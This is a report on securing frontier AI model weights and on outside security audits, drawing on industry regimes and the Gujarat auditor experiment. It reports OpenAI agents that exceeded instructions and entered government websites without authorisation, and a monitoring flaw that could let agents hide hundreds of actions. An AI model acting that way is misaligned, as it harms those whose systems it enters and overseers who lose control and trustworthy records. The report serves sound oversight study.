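A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, stopped training and evaluation of the most capable models after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become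 more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The "security concerns" in the headline were about the model's conduct, not the risk of theft.

OpenAI took all these decisions after incidents or tests of behaviour, mainly to stop its models from escaping, but some of the resulting measures also help keep thieves out. The company reduced employees' standing privileges, removed vulnerable shared services and improved its security logs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting entire research clusters off from the internet, which makes it harder for anyone to send weights out. An employee or supplier with access inside the cluster may still be able to do so.

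The pauses are weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a gap that only a thief could exploit. A model that breaks into another company's systems immediately embarrasses its developer and attracts regulators' attention. A missing control on employees' access may have no visible effect for years, so managers are under less pressure to stop work and fix it.

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is more relevant to theft, since part of the delay was for security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it made the decision independently of any incident. Both companies took a more cautious approach in August, but neither has stopped altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

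### Eroded security or honest limits

Anthropic's revisions can look like evidence that competition weakens security. The company once promised to pause if it couldn't adequately protect its models, but now promises SL4 only if it has a clear lead or its rivals act too. It attributes the change largely to those rivals. It also writes that work on its Roadmap "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is unusually direct evidence that security and speed conflict inside a frontier developer. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

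However, the revision weakened only Anthropic's promises about the future. Williams and Freund stress that its existing ASL-3 measures stayed in place. They disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and risk reports would make the company more transparent. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it might have, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. The company might instead have invoked its exception and played down the extra risk. They would rather the company say openly what it won't do alone than make a promise it would break under pressure.

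The defence of honesty is strongest for SL5, which a developer probably can't reach alone, and weaker for commitments that one company could keep by itself. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval for any release above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted either measure without rivals' cooperation, but it adopted neither.

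Competition can also erode security at a company that is honest about it. A company can truthfully report that it won't pay for SL4 while its competitors don't, which is the competitive pressure that the economic models predict. The clauses are good evidence that rivalry limits what developers are willing to promise, but poor evidence of how well any developer guards its weights today, because a company can do more or less than it has promised.

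The timing of the revisions weakens confidence in voluntary promises generally. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in the same month it activated it, and rewrote its policy before reaching the levels that would have required much stronger security. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as a model approached the Critical threshold, though it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before reaching that threshold. The timing may be innocent, since companies understand a danger better as they get closer to it. But rivals have little reason to rely on a rule that its author can change just before it becomes burdensome.

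Both companies now ask for rules that would bind all developers. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic lobbied for regulation less than its own argument called for. Since then, according to InfoCom, Amodei has presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development. Hours later, OpenAI called for common standards so that developers would not be put at a disadvantage for being careful. It cited its September pause, saying that the pause had hurt it competitively and that it had to make the decision without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

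OpenAI's proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The company published figures as a first step, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also measures only capability, so a shared standard for security would need separate evidence of who could access the weights.

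## How an outside security audit works

Outsiders can use an audit to find out who could access a developer's model weights. An independent body examines evidence against the developer's claims or a standard and reports a conclusion. Accountants and security firms have long done this for banks and software companies. The steps would be much the same at a frontier developer, although its secrets are unusually valuable and its systems change unusually fast.

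### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the developer first agree on the audit's scope, including which networks, sites and models it will cover and which attackers it will consider. A narrow scope can produce a true but misleading result. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose public interface is well defended while its training systems and weight storage are exposed. An auditor who examined only the interface would find it secure, even though a thief could still steal the weights from storage. They therefore recommend considering the whole company and letting auditors widen the scope if they find something worrying.

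Next they choose what to measure the company against. The auditor can check the developer's own claims, such as a promise that two people approve every access request, or compare its defences with an outside standard, such as RAND's 262 controls for SL3. A company that promises little can easily keep its promises, so Brundage and colleagues recommend doing both. They also suggest that auditors write down their tests and success criteria before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

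The contract then specifies which documents, machines and people the auditors may see, where they will work and what they may take away. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The examination usually starts with documents, including security policies, network diagrams and records of past incidents. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* puts documents first, then processes, then technical controls in its steps for checking legal compliance. The technical controls matter most for preventing theft, because server settings, not written policies, determine what an employee can do.

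Interviews help auditors find out where policy and practice differ. Staff know which rules people bend when a deadline is close, who still has an old administrator account, and what happens when the second approver is unavailable. Auditors should speak to engineers as well as managers and compare their answers with the logs.

Then the auditors, or a specialist firm they hire, try to break in. In this penetration test, skilled attackers with the company's permission look for small weaknesses they can combine to reach something valuable. The two sides agree in writing on which systems the testers may attack, whether they may trick employees, who can call off the test, and what to do if they find a real intruder.

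The company sees a draft of the report and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence, but the auditor decides the conclusions and records any objections. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and senior executives, and a summary to the public. The auditor would confirm that the summary was fair.

After the company fixes the flaws, the auditor tests again. A company can fix the exact flaw the testers used and leave a similar one in place, so a good retest repeats the attack with variations.

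### How much confidence an audit can justify

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which an outside body rigorously checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need deep but secure access to information that the public can't see. The proposal covers information security, including theft of model weights, along with misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

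Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, promotes outside audits through the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank launched in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes its aim as making these audits effective and universal in frontier AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, partly from employees of leading AI companies.

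Auditors may do a brief review that relies on what the company tells them, or a long one in which they treat the company's claims with suspicion. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and a higher level justifies more confidence in the auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, some internal documents, signed statements, a few interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
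| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | A partial view inside the models, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Negligence, and basic security failures in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Any system, process or decision, all relevant staff, continuous automated monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware suppliers |
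| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several independent teams with full access, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. Those are small sums for a company that spends many times as much on training a single model. A developer in a race may care more about the time its engineers spend answering auditors' questions.

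Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit focuses on one AI system and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors, so it can establish very little about who could steal the weights. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect basic failures of security controls.

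In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but suggested that early investment might make them possible in 2027. One obstacle is that auditors at these levels need to know that the company has left nothing important out of what it shows them, and someone who carries model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick may leave hardly any trace.

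Assurance levels measure how sure the auditor is, while RAND's security levels measure how strong an attacker the defences can stop. An AAL-3 audit might confirm, with high confidence, that a company has reached only SL2. If an AAL-1 audit supported a claim of SL5, it would be weak evidence for that claim.

### Testing whether one employee could export the weights

Suppose a developer claims that no single employee can export its model weights. The following audit is invented, but it uses ordinary methods.

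The auditor first has to define the terms of the claim. "Employee" might leave out contractors and cloud providers' technicians, and the dispute over Anthropic's use of the word "insiders" centered on a similar question. "Export" could mean copying a whole file at once or taking a little every week. "Weights" should include unfinished versions, backups and test copies as well as the model on sale. The auditor and the developer then agree on a testable version: no one with any kind of access can move more than one gigabyte of weights a month out of the secure area without a second person's approval.

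The developer then lists every copy of its weights. The auditor compares the list with storage records and searches for large unlisted files, because a forgotten copy on an old test server would make the other controls irrelevant.

To find out who can reach those copies, the auditor takes the permissions from the access system instead of a manager's spreadsheet. Researchers with permission to read the weights are easy to identify. The auditor also has to look for people with indirect access: administrators who can grant themselves permission, staff who run the backups, and engineers who can't read the weights but can change the software that enforces the two-person rule.

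Auditors can use records to help check whether people follow that rule. Say the developer logged 3,000 transfers in the past year and the auditor checks 60 at random. If staff skipped the second approval in 5 percent of cases, the sample has a more than 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. But if there was only one improper transfer, the chance of including it is just 2 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single theft. A computer could compare all 3,000 transfers with their approvals, but this works only if the logs are complete and the thief couldn't edit them.

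For the intrusion test, the developer puts a dummy file in the weight store, with the size and format of real weights but no value. Testers receive the accounts and laptops of an ordinary researcher and a storage administrator, and try to get the file out by:

- copying it directly, or in pieces small enough to avoid notice
- reading it through a debugging tool that has full access to the weights
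- approving their own request from a second account
- changing the approval software
- walking out with a portable drive

The auditor notes which attempts set off an alarm and how quickly the security team responds.

Suppose the testers can't export the weights with the researcher's account, but the administrator's account lets them create a second account and use it to approve a transfer. The developer divides that power between two people, and the testers try again and fail. The auditor can now report that testers with these two kinds of access found no way for one person to export the listed copies of the weights during the test period.

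This is narrower than the original claim. A better attacker might succeed with more time, or with a software flaw that nobody has discovered. The developer may have forgotten or hidden a copy of the weights. Someone may have copied them unnoticed before the auditors arrived. Even if the claim is true, it does not establish what two employees could do together.

### What existing reports and tests cover

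Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses suitable controls and keeps reviewing them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

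Under both schemes, the company largely decides which parts of its business to include. A SOC 2 report on a developer's chat service may not cover the research cluster that holds its unreleased models. Neither scheme specifies how strong an attacker the company has to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, yet the assessments reported in December put them only at SL3 or slightly below it.

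A commissioned penetration test measures the risk of theft more directly because the testers actually try to take something. But the developer chooses the target, the rules and the length of the test, and can keep the results private. If testers get in easily, real attackers of similar skill could too. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because a stronger attacker might still succeed, and Brundage and colleagues note that a state's resources are difficult and expensive to imitate.

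*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a different kind of outside assessment. It covers tests of models' dangerous capabilities and of the safeguards against them, and expressly excludes broader auditing. Assessors may confirm a developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them. They may also apply their own methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after proving that they can keep secrets. It also warns, and this applies equally to security, that reviewers who only read documents learn little about how a system performs under stress, because documents describe the intended design.

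Anthropic's policy has provided for both procedural and external reviews. Under the May 2025 version, a third party would check about once a year whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could do that without testing any security measures, for example by confirming that the right managers had approved a security assessment.

Anthropic's current policy puts more weight on external review of its risk reports. Once its models cross the threshold for automating AI research, the company plans to have at least one outside party review these reports. It wants reviewers to be "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". According to Anthropic's list of changes, a trust has been able to request such reviews since April 2026 and can also approve the choice of reviewers.

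A reviewer with the full text can judge the company's reasoning and whether its redactions are justified. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. A similar review of the August 2026 risk report could show whether the redacted caveats to six security controls are serious, but only tests could establish whether the controls work.

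Of these practices, only a penetration test is likely to examine protection against state attackers directly, and only if the developer orders one that imitates them. Auditors are starting to get a standard for that level of protection. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted 43 controls for SL5, which aim to protect against states by 2028 or 2029. The draft begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan.

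### What outsiders have examined so far

No frontier developer appears to have published a full outside audit of how it protects its weights. The assessments behind the December ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic remain private, so outsiders don't know what access the assessors had.

The closest published case is a pilot review of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use,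 but they had not verified the repairs, so the review lacked the retest that would complete an audit.

The review covered the control of AI agents and did not examine theft of the weights by people. The two subjects overlap, since an agent that escapes monitoring might copy files unnoticed.

OpenAI has since agreed to give outsiders more access, again mainly to study how its models behave. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the firms can see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. Apollo's pilot will involve six specialists for four months, according to InfoCom, making it close to AAL-2 in length and depth. It will look for covert sabotage by models.

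Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The signatories of the White House Accord of September 2026 promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under that wording, a developer could probably keep its promise without letting anyone test which attackers could steal its weights.

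### Whether auditors create a new route for theft

Every auditor is one more person a spy could bribe or hack. Auditors may also later work for a competitor, and Reuters reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. An audit firm's network may be less secure than its client's, and a list of the client's unrepaired weaknesses would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service.

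As a precaution, both researchers in the OpenAI pilot had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

Companies negotiating a merger face a similar problem, because each has to show confidential files to a possible rival. They use clean rooms, which are isolated environments for studying the files, and clean teams, whose members see the files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend both for AI audits. They also suggest background checks, legal liability for leaks, and dividing sensitive information among several auditors.

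A security auditor can find out who could copy the weights without reading them. The dummy file in the example contains nothing worth stealing. A prudent developer would keep the full audit report, which lists weak points, on its own secure systems.

Cryptography could let auditors check some facts without seeing the underlying secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could in principle prove that every transfer in a log had two approvals without showing anyone the log. But this wouldn't prove that the log was complete, and such proofs still take too much computing to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested software and secure chips that protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

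These precautions largely answer the objection when a few people make a short visit, but it is stronger against a long placement with an employee's level of access. An embedded evaluator with standing access to the systems that process weights would be the kind of insider that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop under its ASL-3 standard. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping evaluators who test model behaviour away from those systems.

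Confidentiality can also protect the company from embarrassment. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose what it removed. According to InfoCom, OpenAI may withhold information in Apollo's pilot for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI may also remove some evidence from the published reports, but it may not remove conclusions merely because they are unfavourable. This is a sensible compromise, though readers will have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

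Strict secrecy rules may also make employees less willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes one man's account. Whoever is right, an employee who fears dismissal will tell an auditor less, and the auditor may never hear about undocumented shortcuts. The contract should therefore state what staff may discuss.

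### How quickly a finding goes out of date

METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. They announced their findings on 22 October, three months after the end of the period they assessed.

Small changes can quickly make an audit unreliable. Suppose a developer makes 20 changes a week to the permissions, software and networks that protect its model weights, and each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a new way to export the weights. If nobody notices and closes these openings, the chance that at least one exists is 2 percent after a week, 23 percent after three months and 65 percent after a year. With these invented numbers, a yearly audit that was correct when it was done would probably be wrong before the next one.

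Repeating the whole audit every week would be impractical, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change fastest most often. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor fast-changing settings continuously. The paper classifies a company's overall security as slow to change. That makes sense for buildings and staffing, but one altered permission can expose the model's weights, so permissions need continuous checks.

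Under this proposal, a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and the auditor would review or downgrade it when those conditions changed. In the export example, a program could check the permissions every night and alert the auditor if anyone gained the power to approve their own transfers. A similar check on Anthropic's biological weapons filters might have revealed within a day that they were off for its data vendors. An auditor who visited just before the fault began in May 2025 could have missed it for almost a year.

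Continuous monitoring needs a connection out of the secure network, which attackers could try to use as a way in. Brundage and colleagues suggest data diodes, devices that send a small, agreed set of information out but can't carry commands back. The auditors would still have to test the diode and the program that feeds it, because an attacker who controlled them could keep sending reassuring reports during a theft.

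## What other industries show about outside verification

Outside audits of frontier developers are too new to have a track record, but other industries have used outside audits for decades. In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, defence contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. Companies often failed to meet the rules when nobody checked, and some of the checks were unreliable.

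### What a security regime needs to work

In most of these industries, the government or the industry itself stepped in because market forces had left security too weak. The electric grid and the payment card system connect many companies, so one careless member can harm the rest. A break-in at a chemical plant could hurt the neighbours more than the owner, and over 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site. Frontier AI has the same problem, since much of the harm from a security breach could fall on people outside the company.

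Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every regime, and more frequent security gaps where one of them was weak:

- Capable institutions. An overseer needs legal powers, expertise and staff. The electricity industry's own standards body ran a voluntary scheme for years, and some companies didn't fully follow it. Congress gave the body power to penalise them in 2005, after several large blackouts.
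- Clear requirements. Rules can prescribe exact measures, or set a goal and let each company decide how to reach it. The rules for chemical plants set 18 goals, but the government left its cybersecurity guidance for those plants unrevised for more than a decade.
- Verification. Overseers use audits, inspections, automated scans, incident reports and self-attestation, usually in some combination.
- Enforcement. An overseer can fine a company, withdraw its licence or contract, or publicise its failures. Most save the harshest penalties for serious or repeated violations and first give the company time to fix the problem.

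These patterns come from case studies, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are to say which kind of regime gives the best security. An overseer knows how many companies passed an inspection, but rarely how many break-ins the rules prevented. There would be even less data for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and no confirmed thefts of frontier weights.

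The best-documented failures also come from industries that don't much resemble frontier AI. Health care, card payments and defence contracting involve thousands of organisations, many of them small. Nuclear power is a closer match, with few operators, potentially catastrophic accidents and a regulator that can revoke a licence. The regulator makes operators report security problems and sends inspectors where problems recur, but the RAND study has little evidence on how well this works.

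### When companies vouch for themselves

For years the US Department of Defense (DoD) largely took its contractors' word about security. A contractor that kept sensitive but unclassified military information on its own network had to, under its contract, follow a list of security controls from the standards agency NIST. In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General, to find out whether contractors were doing so. The office published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019).

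The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, some because their contracts had expired or they held no such information on their own networks. Adding one contractor from an earlier audit brought the total to ten. The auditors tested security controls at nine of them and looked into a single incident at the tenth.

All nine had deficiencies, many of them basic. At least seven didn't enforce multifactor login, seven allowed weak passwords, six were slow to fix known flaws, and six failed to protect sensitive files on portable drives. The incident at the tenth contractor was worse, because classified information had sat unprotected on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years. The contractor had noticed the problem itself, but neither it nor the responsible agency acted promptly.

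The contractors had accepted the rules, but some didn't think every rule was worth following. One system administrator considered multifactor login a financial hardship for small businesses. Another contractor thought its strong physical security made multifactor login unnecessary. The department's contracting offices had no process for checking compliance before or after awarding a contract, and didn't always know which contractors held sensitive information.

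The auditors didn't choose the nine companies at random, so the result can't establish a failure rate for all 12,075 contractors. But it is hard to dismiss as bad luck. If only 30 percent of contractors lacked multifactor login, a random draw of nine would include seven or more without it about 0.4 percent of the time.

The department has since moved towards third-party verification. Under a rule issued in October 2024, many contractors must pass an independent assessment to stay eligible for contracts. The change took years. In 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* found that an interim rule didn't apply to existing contracts, so security faults at the audited universities and research companies could go undetected. The Inspector General's office still lists two recommendations from the 2019 audit as open. At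 least one concerns the department's chief information officer, whose office had objected to stricter rules on passwords and account locking.

The US health department at first enforced HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records, mainly by relying on organisations to assess themselves. It seldom audited anyone unless there had been a complaint or a breach. Mitch and colleagues report that when the department began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Some probably couldn't comply, since small providers said they didn't have the expertise to complete the risk assessments that the law requires.

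A frontier developer has far more money and technical skill than a small clinic or parts supplier, so it can less easily claim that it is unable to comply, and it should be less likely to lack multifactor login. But it has a stronger motive to skip controls that slow its work, because delays can put it behind its competitors. A defence supplier doesn't face that risk when it adds a login step. The contractors' failures suggest that a company may accept a security rule and then make its own exceptions if nobody checks.

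Self-attestation is even less informative about protection against states, because a developer that truthfully reports having every control in place still doesn't know the attack methods that intelligence services keep secret.

### Certificates for a shop full of holes

Checks by outsiders can also fail. Visa, MasterCard and other card companies require every business that handles card payments to meet a common security standard. The largest merchants need an on-site audit. Most others fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a quarterly scan, in which an outside company probes their website. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested how good these scans are.

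Researchers built a working online shop and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could in principle find 29 of them from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers in the shop's database, which no remote scan can detect. Under the payment card industry's rules, a merchant must fix 26 of the 29 before it gets a certificate.

The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services as an ordinary customer would. After each service's first scan, they fixed only what it required and had the shop scanned again to get it certified.

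| Service | On the industry's approved list? | Price per year | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified a shop with serious flaws. Even Scanner 2 let through seven flaws, all of which the rules require a merchant to fix. A higher price did not guarantee better results, since Scanner 4 uses Scanner 1's technology and gave the same results at a sixth of the price.

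None of the scanners detected that the shop sent customers' login details unencrypted. They all missed both planted openings for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. These openings are hard to detect from outside, and the traffic records show that the scanners tested for them.

The scanning services also found flaws that they let pass. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but only two insisted on a repair. Technical difficulty can't explain why the other four didn't, since they had found the flaw. Merchants choose and pay their scanning service and want a certificate, so a service that demands fewer repairs may be easier to sell. The experiment is consistent with that motive but doesn't establish it.

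To see whether real shops had the same problems, Rahaman and colleagues wrote a scanner that checks for 17 of the flaws without disturbing a live site. They ran it on 1,203 websites that take card payments, and 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed an official scan but couldn't confirm it, so banks that failed to ask for the results may share the blame.

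A remote scan would reveal little about a frontier developer. It can't show which employees have access to model weights, just as it can't show the card numbers in a shop's database. Small merchants need a cheap, automatic check because there are thousands of them, but there are few enough frontier developers to audit each one on site.

The four approved services had passed an initial test supervised by the card industry's council and still issued bad certificates, so accrediting auditors once is not enough. Planting flaws is also a good way to test auditors, because an auditor who misses them is unlikely to find anything subtler. However, people can only plant the kinds of flaw they know about.

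### When passing becomes the aim

In 2013 thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target, which the card industry had marked as compliant with its security standard. Critics of detailed security standards worry about cases like this. A cybersecurity expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues warned that organisations may treat such a standard as a box-ticking exercise and assume that completing it makes them secure.

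In the scanner study, Scanner 2 falsely reported an SQL injection flaw in the menu where customers choose a currency. The researchers had to change code that had nothing wrong with it to get their certificate. Scanner 2 also missed both of the real SQL injection flaws, which were in the login forms.

Detailed rules have advantages too. A security manager who worked under the rules for classified information told RAND that they were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Detailed rules are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a lock is there. But a rule that suits one site may not suit another. A fence makes sense around a chemical warehouse, while a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building would do better to control entry to that building than to fence off the campus.

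Under goal-based rules, the university could make that choice. It could also do too little, so someone has to judge whether its plan is good enough. Reviewers may disagree, and reviewing thousands of plans takes more staff than most regulators have.

Goal-based rules suit frontier AI partly because there are so few developers. An overseer with six or eight to watch could study each one's plan in depth. The threat from state attackers is another reason, because a capable attacker who reads a published list of controls will look for whatever it leaves out. A list can also become outdated, as the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants did, and an AI developer's systems change much faster than a chemical plant does.

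But the audit of defence contractors found failures that a simple checklist would have caught, and several of the incidents at AI developers involved such failures too. A sensible standard for frontier developers would therefore prescribe the basics, such as hardware login keys and two-person approval, and judge the rest by whether skilled testers can steal a dummy model. Many of the regimes in the RAND study already combine fixed rules for things like access control with more freedom over how to deal with insider threats.

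### Too few people to do the checking

Cloud companies need authorisation from a programme called FedRAMP to sell to American government agencies. The programme has struggled to process a growing number of applicants, and some agencies avoided the delays by using services it hadn't authorised.

The office that enforces the health privacy law lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose substantially. At one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations, or one for about every 17,000. In 2024 the health department's inspector general also found that the office's audits were too narrow in scope to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

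Sixty investigators with the right skills would be plenty for frontier AI, but an overseer would have to compete with the developers for the same scarce specialists. It could fill every position and still have no one able to judge whether a company's isolated network would keep out state-backed attackers.

Delays could do more damage in AI than in cloud services. A developer racing its competitors would be under great pressure to launch without a certificate if it had to wait two months in a queue, and its customers might accept this, as the agencies did. The overseer would also be under pressure to clear the backlog, and could do so by examining each applicant less carefully.

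### An experiment on who hires the auditor

Money and staff don't help much if auditors have a reason to overlook problems. The best evidence is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But the factories chose their auditors and paid them about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around $800. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

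The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half, chosen at random, carried on as before. The other half got a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the factory. It was fixed at about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
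- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to factories still using it. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

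The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. A switch to better auditors therefore can't explain the change.

Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary across factories). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's approach to enforcement, under which factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close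 factories or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it didn't measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and carried on as before. The new system also didn't get more factories to submit reports. About 30 percent of the factories under it submitted none each year, and the worst polluters had the most to gain from not reporting.

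### What this means for a developer that picks its own auditor

When companies choose their own auditors, a firm known for strictness loses business to one that is easier to please, so auditors have a reason to be lenient even if nobody bribes them. Duflo and colleagues believe that this conflict of interest exists wherever outside auditors work, and they knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor directly. Frontier AI has followed this pattern so far, with OpenAI and Anthropic choosing the outside organisations that evaluate them.

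Having only a few developers could make the conflict worse. A Gujarat audit team that lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, but a firm that specialises in frontier AI may lose a sixth of its market if it loses one developer. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

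Having so few auditors could also help, because each one's reputation matters more and a scandal over a false certificate would be hard to recover from. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give better incentives for this reason, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

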